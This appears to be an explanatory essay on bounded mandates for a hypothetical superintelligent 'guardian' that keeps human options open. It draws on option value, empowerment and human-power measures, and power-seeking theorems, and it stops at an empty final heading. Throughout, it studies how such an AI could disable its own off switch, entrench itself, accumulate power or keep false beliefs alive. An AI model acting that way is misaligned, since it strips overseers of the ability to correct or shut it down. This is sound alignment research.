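# Bounded mandates to preserve human options: floors, limited horizons and expiry dates for a superintelligent guardian

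## What it means to order an AI to keep human options open

An option-preservation mandate is an instruction to an AI system to keep certain future choices available to humans. It leaves humans to decide what kind of society to aim for. The idea is hypothetical and comes from the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. A guardian is an AI system that has such a mandate and the authority to carry it out.

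The wording of the order matters a great deal. An order to keep as many options open as possible has no stopping point, and it may give the guardian reason to gather power and hold on to it. The guardian might not have that reason if it were ordered to keep a few named options open, to look only ten years ahead, or to stand down after ten years.

### Why anyone would give the order

The case for the mandate starts from ignorance about values. Plato and many later writers described societies they thought were perfect, and many of those now read as dystopias. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that any utopia designed today would probably look just as bad to better-informed descendants. It instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society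 can still reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Similarly, a teenager with no career in mind can still know that a good education keeps careers open. The essay's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes preserving optionality and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. These two requirements are in some tension, since somebody has to maintain the stability.

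*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same reasoning on a much smaller scale, to AI systems and their individual users. When a system's estimate of what a person wants is uncertain or conflicted, the paper recommends protecting the person's future options before committing strongly to an objective that may be mistaken.

Ignorance alone would not justify much caution if people could reverse every error. Economists worked out why irreversibility matters in the 1970s, and Fisher (1997) restates their model in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. In the first period, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of land or leave it alone. Development is permanent, and by the second period the planner will know what it is worth.

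The model carries over to larger commitments. Suppose humanity could bind itself today, for good, to one form of world government. Binding brings an immediate gain of 2. Later the arrangement will prove to be worth either +10 or −10, with equal odds, against 0 for staying unbound. Someone who simply averages the later outcomes scores binding at 2 and waiting at 0, and so binds. Someone who expects to know more later scores waiting at 5, because half the time the arrangement proves good and they adopt it then (10), and half the time it proves bad and they decline it (0). The choice flips. The gap between the two scores for waiting is the option value:

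option value = E[max(bind later, stay unbound)] − max(E[bind later], E[stay unbound]) = 5 − 0 = 5

Here E means the average over what might turn out to be true. Fisher shows that this quantity is never negative and does not depend on a dislike of risk. It does require uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn more before taking that step, as the OECD explains in its account of cost-benefit analysis.

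Option value is never negative, but keeping options open can still be the wrong choice. In this model, waiting means giving up the immediate gain of 2, and if that gain had been 6, binding at once would have been correct. Keeping an option open also adds no option value if nobody will ever learn anything about it. The economics therefore gives a good reason to protect particular choices that humans may come to understand better, but only a weak reason to accumulate choices without limit.

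A guardian may need power to protect human options, but that power is itself a threat to them. A guardian strong enough to stop anyone from abolishing elections could abolish them too. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes preventing autocracy as a key way to keep options open, but also warns that plans built around one leading AI project could produce a single extremely powerful entity. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, find a version of this conflict in a toy model. Their robot aims to increase human power, measured by people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. One human has a pause button and a destroy button, and the robot can disable either. Although its objective doesn't include self-protection, the robot disables the destroy button for most settings of the model, because a destroyed robot can never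 help again and the human's power falls permanently. It leaves the pause button working unless the human is too likely to press one of the buttons or the robot's help is worth too much. The model includes only one human and a handful of assumed probabilities, so it doesn't show how often a real system would act this way.

### The running case: three options and four mandates

Picture a guardian with authority over a large share of the world's computing, transport and security systems. Its order is to keep three options open to humans:

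- to choose and replace their governments;
- to leave and settle elsewhere, on Earth or off it;
- to switch the guardian off.

These options can conflict. A guardian that humans have switched off cannot stop a coup. Voters may elect a government that forbids emigration. A distant settlement might arm itself and threaten the people who stayed behind. Any guardian will therefore have to trade some options against others, and the wording of the mandate determines which trades count as good.

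| Version | What the guardian must do | How far ahead results count | When its authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing mandate | Make human options, beginning with the three, as many and as secure as it can; more is always better | No cutoff | No set date |
| Floor mandate | Keep each of the three at a stated level, and do no more | No cutoff | No set date |
| Ten-year horizon | Same as the maximizing mandate | Ten years from each decision | No set date |
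| Ten-year term | Same as the maximizing mandate | No cutoff | Ten years after it starts |

Here the floor is a 99 percent chance, in any given year, that humans who try to use the option succeed. The number is arbitrary, but it matters that a guardian can reach it, because a mandate to keep open "as many options as possible" sets no level that would be enough. Each bounded version changes only one feature of the maximizing mandate, so any difference in the guardian's incentives comes from that feature.

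### States, actions and rewards

Arguments about what a guardian has reason to do require a model of how it makes choices. The usual one is the Markov decision process, which comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. Sutton and Barto define its parts in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

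Time is divided into steps, which are one year long for the guardian. The *state* is everything about the present that affects the future, including which governments hold elections, how many ships can carry settlers and whether the off switch works. An *action* is something the guardian can do in that state, such as funding a shipyard or guarding a ballot. After each action, the world moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, and the guardian receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the result. In the simplest version of the running case, the reward is one point for each of the three options that is open that year. For each state, a *policy* gives the probability that the guardian takes each action.

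The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Any history that affects those probabilities must be included in the state. For example, the state for a guardian with a ten-year term must include the number of years remaining, because the same action leads to different outcomes in year two and year ten.

The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over time, and this is where the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), comes in. The textbook calls it the discount rate. The total that the agent tries to make as large as possible on average is the return:

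G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ the reward at the step after it, and so on. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes farsighted. γ is used partly to keep the total reward finite. One point a year forever adds up to infinity, but with discounting it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from it under a given policy. POWER, the measure behind the best-known theorems on power-seeking, averages a state's best achievable value over many possible goals.

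Two of the textbook's remarks about reward matter more for a guardian than for its example of a robot that collects soda cans. The first is that a reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it, so a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for capturing pieces. A mandate in this form doesn't restrict the means, so if seizing every shipyard keeps emigration open more reliably than leaving the shipyards alone, the guardian scores higher by seizing them. The second is that the agent must not be able to change the calculation of reward arbitrarily, since that calculation defines the task. This is a much stronger assumption for a superintelligence with authority over the world's computers than for a small robot.

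### Three meanings of "short-term"

People call an agent "short-term" if it gives later results less weight, plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, or holds its authority for a fixed time. A guardian can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose a programme to build settlement ships would close off other human options worth one point a year for ten years. From the fifteenth year, it would permanently add options worth three points a year. Should the guardian start the programme?

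The first guardian discounts the future but has no planning cutoff or end date. With γ at 0.9, it would lose about 6.5 points by building the ships and gain about 6.9, so it builds them. With γ at 0.8, it would lose about 4.5 and gain about 0.7, so it does not. Discounting shrinks the weight on a distant year but never to zero, so a large enough benefit a century away can still change what the guardian does today.

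The guardian with the ten-year horizon gives equal weight to every year within its window and none to later years, such as the fifteenth. It therefore sees a loss of 10 and no benefit, and refuses. Because the window moves forward each year and the guardian's authority has no end date, it refuses again the following year and is still refusing in year thirty.

Now suppose the guardian has a ten-year term and is farsighted, with γ at 0.999, which is effectively no discounting for a decision of this size. Building loses about 10 points and gains close to 3,000, so the guardian builds, although its term will end several years before the first ship sails. This calculation assumes that the programme outlives the guardian's authority. If a later government might cancel it, the guardian has reason to try to prevent that before leaving office.

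Machine-learning researchers have run into the same confusion. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) distinguish tasks in which nothing after the deadline counts from tasks that go on indefinitely, where the deadline only divides training into convenient pieces. With a fixed deadline the sum of rewards is finite, so γ can equal 1 and the agent need not discount future rewards. Their smallest example has two places, A and B. At each step the agent can stay in A for no points or move to B for one point, but once in B it cannot leave and loses a point every step. An agent that knows how much time is left learns to wait in A until the last step and then move, so that the penalties fall after the deadline.

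The example also distinguishes the three guardians, though the arithmetic here is not in the paper. An agent that discounts and has no deadline jumps at once if γ is below 0.5, and otherwise never jumps. An agent with a rolling horizon of several steps always plans to jump at the end of its window, but the window keeps moving, so it never jumps. A farsighted agent whose authority is about to end does not jump, because it still counts the penalties that come after it has gone. An agent jumps at the last minute only if its authority ends on the same date as the period over which it counts outcomes.

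The paper's experiments with a simulated one-legged hopping robot support the same conclusion. When only the reward within a 300-step run counted, the robot learned to throw itself forward at the end for extra distance, and it would have fallen over had the run continued. When Pardo and colleagues trained the robot on shorter runs of 200 steps, but had it estimate the value of what would come after the cutoff, it learned to hop for at least a million steps. The comparison with a guardian is loose, since the robot could continue after the cutoff and a guardian whose term has expired cannot. Still, both robots trained under time limits, and only the one that ignored everything past the limit learned to throw itself forward.

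### Power and entrenchment

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, power is an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. This definition borrows from the sociologist Max Weber. Every version of the guardian needs some power in this sense, because it could not otherwise stop a coup or keep a spaceport open.

A guardian entrenches itself when it makes its own position harder for humans to reduce or remove. The term comes from law and political science. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, Levinson and Sachs (2015) use it for the ways officeholders insulate themselves and their favoured policies from the normal processes of democratic change.

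A guardian can have power without entrenchment, or entrenchment without much power. For example, a guardian that commands every port and satellite but hands them back whenever a parliament votes for it has enormous power and no entrenchment. A guardian that only counts ballots has little power, but it is quite entrenched if it has quietly made itself the only system able to count them.

Levinson and Sachs also distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through the rules for elections, legislation and constitutional amendment, from functional entrenchment, which achieves the same result through ordinary policy. The guardian could entrench itself formally by obtaining a law under which only a unanimous vote of all nations can shut it down. It could also leave the off switch intact but run hospitals and power grids in such a way that nobody dares to use it. This functional entrenchment is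 harder to police because inspecting the switch would reveal nothing wrong.

Policies can become entrenched along with the agent that enforces them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how to make an institution last by writing a constitution, giving an advanced AI the goal of enforcing it, and then giving that AI the means to do so. A guardian with an option-preservation mandate closely fits this description, except that its constitution is supposed to keep things changeable. The extreme outcome is usually called lock-in, a state that society cannot escape. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* objects that this definition misses cases in which powerful agents shape society a certain way and keep it so, whether or not escape is possible. The term "entrenchment" has the advantage of covering smaller degrees, such as raising the vote needed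 for a shutdown from half to two thirds.

Levinson and Sachs ask how to distinguish entrenchment from ordinary democratic politics. The same question arises for a guardian that does its job well, because people will be reluctant to switch it off. A workable test is to compare life after a shutdown with life before the guardian took the job. If people would only return to where they started, their reluctance to lose the guardian doesn't count against it. If they would end up worse off than when they started, because the skills, institutions or machines they used to rely on have gone, then the guardian has entrenched itself, whether or not it planned to.

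## A mandate to keep as many futures open as possible

A guardian told to maximize human options needs a way to count them, or it cannot tell whether a second spaceport makes up for a closed polling station. The two main measures researchers have proposed for a single person are how much difference the person's actions could make to the world and how many goals the person could reach.

### Influence and goals

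Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed the first measure as a general alternative to utility functions that designers have to tune case by case. They defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what happens next. In telecommunications, a channel's capacity is the most information it can carry. Here the action goes in at one end and the later state of the world comes out at the other:

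empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the action and S′ is the later state. I(A; S′), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the later state provides about which action the person took. The maximum is taken over all the ways the person could choose among the actions. Someone facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If two of the doors lead to the same room, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.6 bits. If a guard decides the room whichever door the person opens, empowerment is zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the measure concerns only potential influence, so a population's ability to emigrate counts fully even if no one ever leaves.

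The second measure asks what the influence is good for. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, developed it for an AI system that serves many people without guessing what any of them currently wants. They revised it in 2026. A goal is any set of world states that a person might want to bring about. For each goal g, the AI estimates the person's capability C(g), which is the probability that they would reach the goal if they tried, reduced by a discount factor for each step of delay. The person's power is then

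I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. If a person can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching any one of them, each C is 1, the sum is k, and the person has log₂ k bits. Eight settlements to choose from make 3 bits, and sixteen make 4. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which favours reliable options over doubtful ones. With ζ at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, two certain goals are worth 1 bit. Four goals with a 50 percent chance each are worth nothing, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

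The two measures can rank the same choices in opposite order. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has four possible goals and three steps to act, and an AI can activate one of two control panels. The first panel has seven switches that affect nothing the person cares about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The second panel lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or never, which gives only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An AI that maximizes empowerment therefore activates the first panel, which leaves every goal out of reach. Adding switches or steps widens the gap in empowerment without limit. A guardian that maximizes empowerment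 could give people billions of ways to decorate a virtual world while leaving them unable to replace their government.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably attain many distinct goals, their empowerment must be at least a certain size. High empowerment, however, doesn't guarantee that a person can attain their goals. Between the two lies a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. For example, a ballot with two candidates might elect the voter's choice 90 percent of the time and otherwise elect nobody. If someone rewires it so that each vote counts for the other candidate, the voter's choice never wins, but an observer who knows the wiring still learns 0.9 bits about what the voter wanted, exactly as much as before.

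These are constructed cases, so the paper also compares the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome is a possible goal and nothing has been rewired. Even then, the same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation only 58 percent of the time. Goal revelation and a lower bound computed from goal attainment agreed 42 percent of the time. Goal attainment is clearly the better of the two measures for a guardian whose job is to keep elections and emigration usable, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these quantities is a safe objective by itself.

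### Where the stopping point goes missing

A guardian serves billions of people, so it needs a single score for all of them. Heitzig and Potham derive one from axioms, which are conditions they think any reasonable score should satisfy. The power of everyone alive at a given moment comes to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum now runs over people and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the score favours those with little power. Two further steps combine P across time, with a discount factor, and across chance outcomes.

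At each of these steps, an axiom requires the result to be strictly increasing in its inputs. If one person becomes slightly more able to reach one goal and nothing else changes, the total must go up. A score that levelled off once everyone had enough would violate the axiom, so no setting of the parameters can produce one.

The incentive doesn't fade as people become better off, either. Suppose the guardian doubles the number of goals that every person can be sure of reaching. Each person gains one bit, so by the formula P rises by exactly ξ, whether people started with two goals or two million. The next doubling may take far more ships, land and computing power than the last, but it adds just as much to P. If the list of goals is finite, P has a theoretical maximum, reached when everyone can immediately have anything on the list. In practice no guardian would get there, because people's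 goals conflict.

The 2026 paper's objective limits how many options an AI should offer, because people make mistakes when they choose from long menus, but it doesn't limit how far the AI should improve their judgement. If a person prefers the right option to each wrong one by odds of about 20 to 1, and ζ is 2, the best menu has 19 options. At that length the person picks the intended option only 53 percent of the time and has 2.4 bits of power, against 4.2 for someone who never errs. A longer menu would make the person worse off, so an AI following this objective would stop adding options and turn to improving the person's judgement. If it could raise the odds to about 55 to 1, the best menu would grow to 54 options and the person's power to 3.8 bits.

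### Extra weight for people with the least power

The parameter ξ gives this maximizing objective something like a floor. Each person contributes 2^(−ξI) to the sum, and a smaller sum is better. Someone with no choice contributes 1, while someone with a great many options contributes almost nothing, so giving them even more can barely reduce the sum. Heitzig and Potham prove as a corollary that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people, each starting with one binary choice, can make up for taking away a person's last binary choice.

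Suppose eight settlers on a distant outpost can each only stay or leave. If ξ is 3, each contributes ⅛ and the sum is 1. If the guardian strands one of them, that settler alone contributes 1, and the sum stays above 1 whatever the guardian gives the other seven, so it never has reason to strand anyone.

With a ninth settler, the sum starts at 1.125. If the guardian strands one settler and uses the freed resources to give the other eight a choice of eight destinations each, the sum falls to about 1.016. The guardian counts a lower sum as better, so it strands the settler. A floor mandate would forbid this no matter how many other people would gain.

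Raising ξ protects a person's last choice against gains to more people. At ξ = 33, it is protected against gains to about 8.6 billion others, more than the world's present population. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham used ξ = 1, which protects it against gains to only one other person. At that value, people well above the bottom have little protection, because giving two extra options to an equally well-off neighbour makes up for taking one away. As ξ grows, the objective approaches a rule of always helping whoever has the least power. This rule sets no level of power that is enough for that person, so the guardian keeps going after everyone has a comfortable life.

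The weighting also protects the amount of choice a person has, but not any particular choice. Another axiom, neutrality, requires a person's power to depend only on how attainable their goals are, not on what those goals are. Suppose a woman can reach any of 1,000 settlements and bring about any of three governments, and the list of goals counts these as 1,003 separate items. If the guardian permanently fixes the government, she loses two items, or 0.003 bits, and two new settlements make up for the loss.

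If the list instead pairs every settlement with every government, it has 3,000 items, and she loses 1.6 bits if the government is fixed. The same loss of democracy therefore counts as trivial or serious depending on how someone wrote the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others and that this can distort the measure. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal. This moves the choice from the list's author to whoever decides how finely the AI's model divides up the world.

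### Soft maximization

Neither version of the proposal has the AI always take the highest-scoring action. The measure almost certainly misses something about power, and the AI's model of the world will contain errors. An agent that pushed the score as high as possible might wreck whatever the score left out. Heitzig and Potham therefore recommend soft maximization, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

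probability of action a ∝ 2^(β·Q(a))

Q(a) is the long-run score of action a, in bits, and β (beta) sets how strongly the agent favours high scores. When β is 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best action. Suppose the guardian can only seize the shipyards or leave them alone, and seizing them scores one bit more. It seizes them two times out of three if β is 1, and 97 percent of the time if β is 5.

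Softening changes how often the guardian acts on its ranking, not the ranking itself. This matters a great deal for actions that are hard to reverse. If the choice about the shipyards comes up every year, even the guardian with β at 1 has only about a 1 in 59,000 chance of leaving them alone for ten years running. A low β also makes the guardian take clearly worse actions more often, including ones that harm people. Soft maximization is a sensible precaution against small errors in the measure, but it doesn't bound the mandate.

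The 2025 paper includes a small test of the approach. A simulated robot shared a grid of cells with one human stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go, and it treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is good evidence that the objective can produce helpful behaviour without any information about what the person wants. It is weak evidence about power-seeking, because the robot had no off switch to disable and no resources to hoard.

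### What such an agent would do about its own off switch

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some of the behaviour they expect is less welcome. The clearest case is the robot with two buttons, which usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it.

In the model, the human has y bits of power while the robot is active and x bits while it is not. Each working button adds one bit, because the human might want either to press it or to leave it alone. At each step, the robot expects the human to choose a pause with probability p and destruction with probability q.

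In the paper's numerical example, y is 100, x is 90 and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The pause button adds one bit at every step and subtracts ten bits whenever the human uses it. In the simulation, the robot keeps the button if p is below about 1 in 11. The destroy button also adds one bit, but pressing it subtracts ten bits at every later step. By the appendix's approximation, the robot keeps that button only if q is below roughly 1 in 1,000.

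Even these thresholds look too high. Under the paper's objective, a step on which one human has I bits scores −2^(−ξηI), where η (eta) sets the aversion to uneven power over time. The appendix's calculation for the buttons uses −I^(−ξη) instead, which penalizes a ten-bit loss far less. Redoing the calculation with the paper's objective and ξη = 1 gives the same pattern but much lower thresholds. The robot then keeps the pause button only if p is below about 1 in 1,000, and the destroy button only if q is below about 1 in 400,000.

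In both calculations, the most important quantity is y − x, the power the human gains from the robot's help. A guardian that runs the spaceports and protects the elections would make this difference very large. The better it did its job, the less willing it would be to let anyone switch it off, even briefly.

The proof assumes a robot that always takes the best action, so it doesn't directly apply to a soft maximizer. More importantly, the robot in the model never malfunctions, so pressing the destroy button can't protect the human from anything, which is the main reason for having one. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance, at every step, of breaking down or turning against human power. That would give the destroy button a value it lacks in this model and discourage the robot from making people depend on the robot. They haven't tested how the robot would then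 treat the buttons.

Heitzig and Potham's other predictions are more speculative. They expect the agent to protect its own existence and functioning more generally, and in some cases to gain more power than it gives. For example, an AI that shares all its research findings may be the only one able to understand, and therefore use, some of them. They call this inadvertent power seeking, and consider it debatable whether it is a problem when human power also rises. It probably is a problem for a guardian, because people who have twice as many options as before, but face a system with a thousand times its former power, depend entirely on that system's objective staying the same. The theorems on power-seeking concern how general such tendencies are.

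The agent might also mislead people about one another. If everyone would cooperate only because they wrongly believed that others would, and cooperation gave everyone more options, the objective would favour keeping up the false belief.

Some of the 2026 model's predictions are reassuring. If a human gives the wrong command 10 percent of the time, the robot asks for confirmation once before it acts. It would also make binding promises about how it will respond to commands, because people can reach more of their goals when they can predict what the robot will do. Heitzig and Potham call for thorough independent attempts to break the whole approach. That seems right, because the objective has so far been tested in only one learning experiment, which involved a key and a door.

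### The case for maximizing anyway

A mandate that guarantees specific options has to list them, and lists leave things out. The three options in the running case don't include having children, speaking in private or refusing an alteration to one's own brain, so a guardian with only the floor mandate would have no reason to protect any of these. Its designers could add them, but not options that nobody has thought of yet.

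Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem by requiring every possible state of the world to belong to at least one goal that a person might have. The guardian needs a model of how the world works and how people pursue goals, but nobody has to list the fundamental capabilities in advance, which Heitzig and Potham note has proved difficult. If a technology invented in fifty years made a new kind of freedom possible, the guardian would count that freedom as soon as its model of the world could represent it.

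This argument is strong when the case for the mandate rests on ignorance about values, because people who don't know what a good future looks like probably don't know which options they will need to reach it. But neutrality also makes the protection weak, because the guardian would give some weight to a freedom nobody had listed and still trade it away for enough new settlements. Heitzig and Potham also mention using the same measure as a constraint, so that long-run human power must not fall. That would keep the broad coverage without requiring the guardian to keep increasing that power.

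## What the power-seeking theorems prove about long and short horizons

Heitzig and Potham's robot disables its destroy button under one objective. It might have left the button alone under another, so the example can't show how common the behaviour is. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about what optimal agents do across whole families of goals. They used the same kind of model as the guardian's, a Markov decision process. Some of the theorems hold at every discount factor, and others only when the agent doesn't discount the future at all. The difference matters because a horizon limit would be an easy way to make a guardian safe if only farsighted agents had reason to seek power.

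### POWER in a world of eight states

Turner and colleagues illustrate the theory with a world of eight states. The agent starts at a junction and has three moves. One leads to Off, a state that it can never leave, which stands for shutdown. Moving left takes the agent through a passage to two rooms. It can stay in one of them, L, indefinitely, but after visiting the other it has to return to L at the next step. Moving right takes it through another passage to a similar pair, R and its neighbour, but there it can stay in either room.

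POWER measures how well placed an agent is before anyone knows its goal. Draw a goal at random, work out the best the agent could do from a given state, and average over many draws:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the largest discounted total reward the agent can expect to collect starting from state s, and E is the average over goals. Subtracting R(s), the reward for already being in s, removes the part the agent can't influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

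In the example, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in Off receives the same number forever, which averages 1/2 over goals. An agent in R can pick the better of two rooms and stay there, so it gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. For an agent in L, let a be L's reward and b its neighbour's. If a is larger, the agent stays and gets a at every step. If b is larger, it alternates b, a, b, a, and the weighted average is (b + γa)/(1 + γ). In both cases the weighted average equals (max(a, b) + γa)/(1 + γ), and averaging this over goals gives (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

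| | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of Off | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| POWER of L | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| POWER of R | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| R's lead over Off | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| R's lead over L | 0.000 | 0.056 | 0.083 |

R's advantage over L depends on the agent's horizon. Both states offer equally good choices for the next step, and they differ only after that, because the agent can't stay next to L. An agent that gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next step therefore gains almost nothing from being at R instead of L.

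R's lead over Off is 1/6 at every discount factor. Shutdown takes away as much of the agent's choice at the next step as at each later one, so it makes no difference how the agent weights the steps. The lead is also 1/6 for a guardian that gives equal weight to the next ten years and none to later years.

A temporary shutdown reduces POWER by less than a permanent one. If humans switch the agent off for one step and it then wakes up in R, it loses its choice for that step only. The step has a weight of 1 − γ, so POWER falls by (1 − γ)/6. That is 1/6,000 when γ is 0.999, 1/60 when γ is 0.9, and close to the full 1/6 when γ is close to 0. This calculation isn't in the paper, but it agrees with a general bound there. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. So a farsighted agent loses very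 little from a pause that is certain to end, while a short-sighted one loses about as much as it would from being off forever. Shortening a guardian's horizon therefore makes it harder to get the guardian to accept inspections and temporary shutdowns.

POWER also has an advantage over empowerment, the measure of influence that Klyubin and colleagues proposed, because it has the discount factor built in. Empowerment requires someone to choose how many steps ahead to look, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the result flips depending on whether that number is odd or even.

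This measure of power assumes that the agent can find the best plan for any goal. Under that assumption, a lottery player has the power to win because they could pick the winning numbers, even though they don't know what those numbers are. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues sketch a variant that counts only the plans an agent knows how to find. The two versions should differ less for a superintelligence than for anybody else.

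### What "most reward functions" means

The eight-state calculation used one particular way of drawing goals at random, and other ways can reverse the ranking. If the agent's only possible goal is to be in Off, then Off has the most POWER. The theorems don't require a choice of distribution because they compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself.

A reward function assigns points to states. Its *orbit* is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling which state gets which number of points. For example, a goal that gives one point in each of the left-hand rooms and nothing elsewhere makes L better than R. Swapping the points of the left-hand rooms with those of the right-hand rooms produces a goal that makes R better than L. Every goal that favours L can be turned into one that favours R in this way.

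The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose γ is 0.5, R's neighbour is worth 1, L's neighbour is worth 0.9, and every other state is worth 0. From R, the agent moves to the neighbour and stays there, averaging 1. From L, it has to keep returning to L, so it averages 0.6. If the neighbours' values are swapped, R yields 0.9 and L about 0.67, so R is ahead in both cases. Goals like this one put R ahead overall.

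Turner and colleagues compare the counting to a vote. Each member of an orbit votes for whichever of two states (or actions) it favours, and abstains if it favours neither. A claim that "most" reward functions favour one option holds if that option wins or ties the vote in every orbit. A tie is enough for the basic results, but the theorems also give conditions under which the option must win in at least one orbit.

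This statement is strong because it covers every orbit and doesn't depend on any guess about the distribution of goals. It is also peculiar because it counts every rearrangement equally, including those that no designer would write down. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to end up in a real system.

### Results for every discount factor

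Two of the propositions hold for all values of γ from 0 to 1, and one of them concerns POWER. If every course the future could usefully take from one state has a counterpart starting from another, after swapping state labels, the second state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. By this test, R has at least as much POWER as L for most reward functions, and each has at least as much as Off.

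The other proposition concerns actions. If one action opens up a relabelled copy of everything that another action opens up, then the first action leads to at least as much POWER, and is at least as likely to be optimal, for most reward functions. The main side condition is that the agent can't reach the same states by a third route. Moving right beats moving left by this test. The advantage may be small, but it exists whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, the two actions can tie.

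Seeking options in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room that contains a vase would tend not to smash the vase straight away, because doing so would permanently reduce the robot's later options.

The propositions hold at every horizon because the copy must match step by step. If one branch reaches a good position in three steps and the other in two, the proposition doesn't apply. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries as hard to satisfy, and for a guardian they would be very hard to satisfy. Seizing the world's shipyards might take two years, provoke a blockade and leave half the yards damaged, so the future that followed wouldn't be a copy of the future without the seizure plus some extra ships. A choice about whether to accept a second, identical data centre with no downside comes much closer to the theorem's conditions, but few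 choices about power have no downside.

### Results for agents that do not discount

The remaining theorems drop the step-by-step matching. They apply to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run, which is how Turner and colleagues treat γ = 1. That average depends only on the state the agent finally stays in, or the cycle of states it repeats forever, and not on the route it takes to get there.

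If one branch of a fork leads to a set of lasting patterns, and the other leads to a separate, larger set that contains a relabelled copy of the first, most reward functions favour the larger set. Therefore, for any given state, most reward functions don't make the agent settle there permanently. Shutdown is usually a single permanent state in these models, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. For example, if there are eleven possible resting states with independent random rewards, shutdown is the best for only one reward function in eleven.

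Turner and colleagues use Pac-Man as a larger example. A player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Under almost any other scoring rule, farsighted players would still tend to avoid the ghosts.

The passages in the eight-state world show why these results need γ = 1, though the following count isn't in the paper. There are 28 easily satisfied goals that give one point in six of the eight states and nothing in the other two. In the vote on actions, a goal favours moving right over moving to Off if right is among the best of the three moves and Off isn't. For an agent that counts only its long-run average, seven of these goals favour moving right, one favours Off, and the rest are ties. With any γ between 0 and 1, the agent also counts the one step it spends in the passage, which might be one of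 the worthless states. Only six goals then favour moving right, because moving left is better if the worthless states are Off and the right-hand passage. Seven favour Off, so Off wins the vote.

This remains true however close γ comes to 1, although by γ = 0.999 Off beats moving right by only one point in about a thousand under most of those seven goals. A result about agents that don't discount therefore may not hold for agents that barely discount. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave the matching result about behaviour to future work.

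Seeking more POWER isn't always optimal, either, because the most powerful position may be out of the way. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to an early version of the theorems, illustrates this with education. College leads to two careers. Trade school leads to a third, and its graduates can still go on to college, so it keeps all three careers open. If only the final career matters, trade school's POWER is 3/4 and college's is 2/3. But if someone's ideal career is equally likely to be any of the three, going straight to college is the better choice two times in three. An appendix to the paper reports an environment with the same numbers.

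None of the theorems covers resource accumulation, the behavior that worries people most. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents, but they call this an extrapolation. Their model has only one agent, and they say they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking would disempower others. The proofs also assume that the agent sees the whole state of a finite world and acts optimally. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the approach beyond optimal agents, including to some satisficers, which accept any plan that is good enough.

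### What follows for a horizon limit

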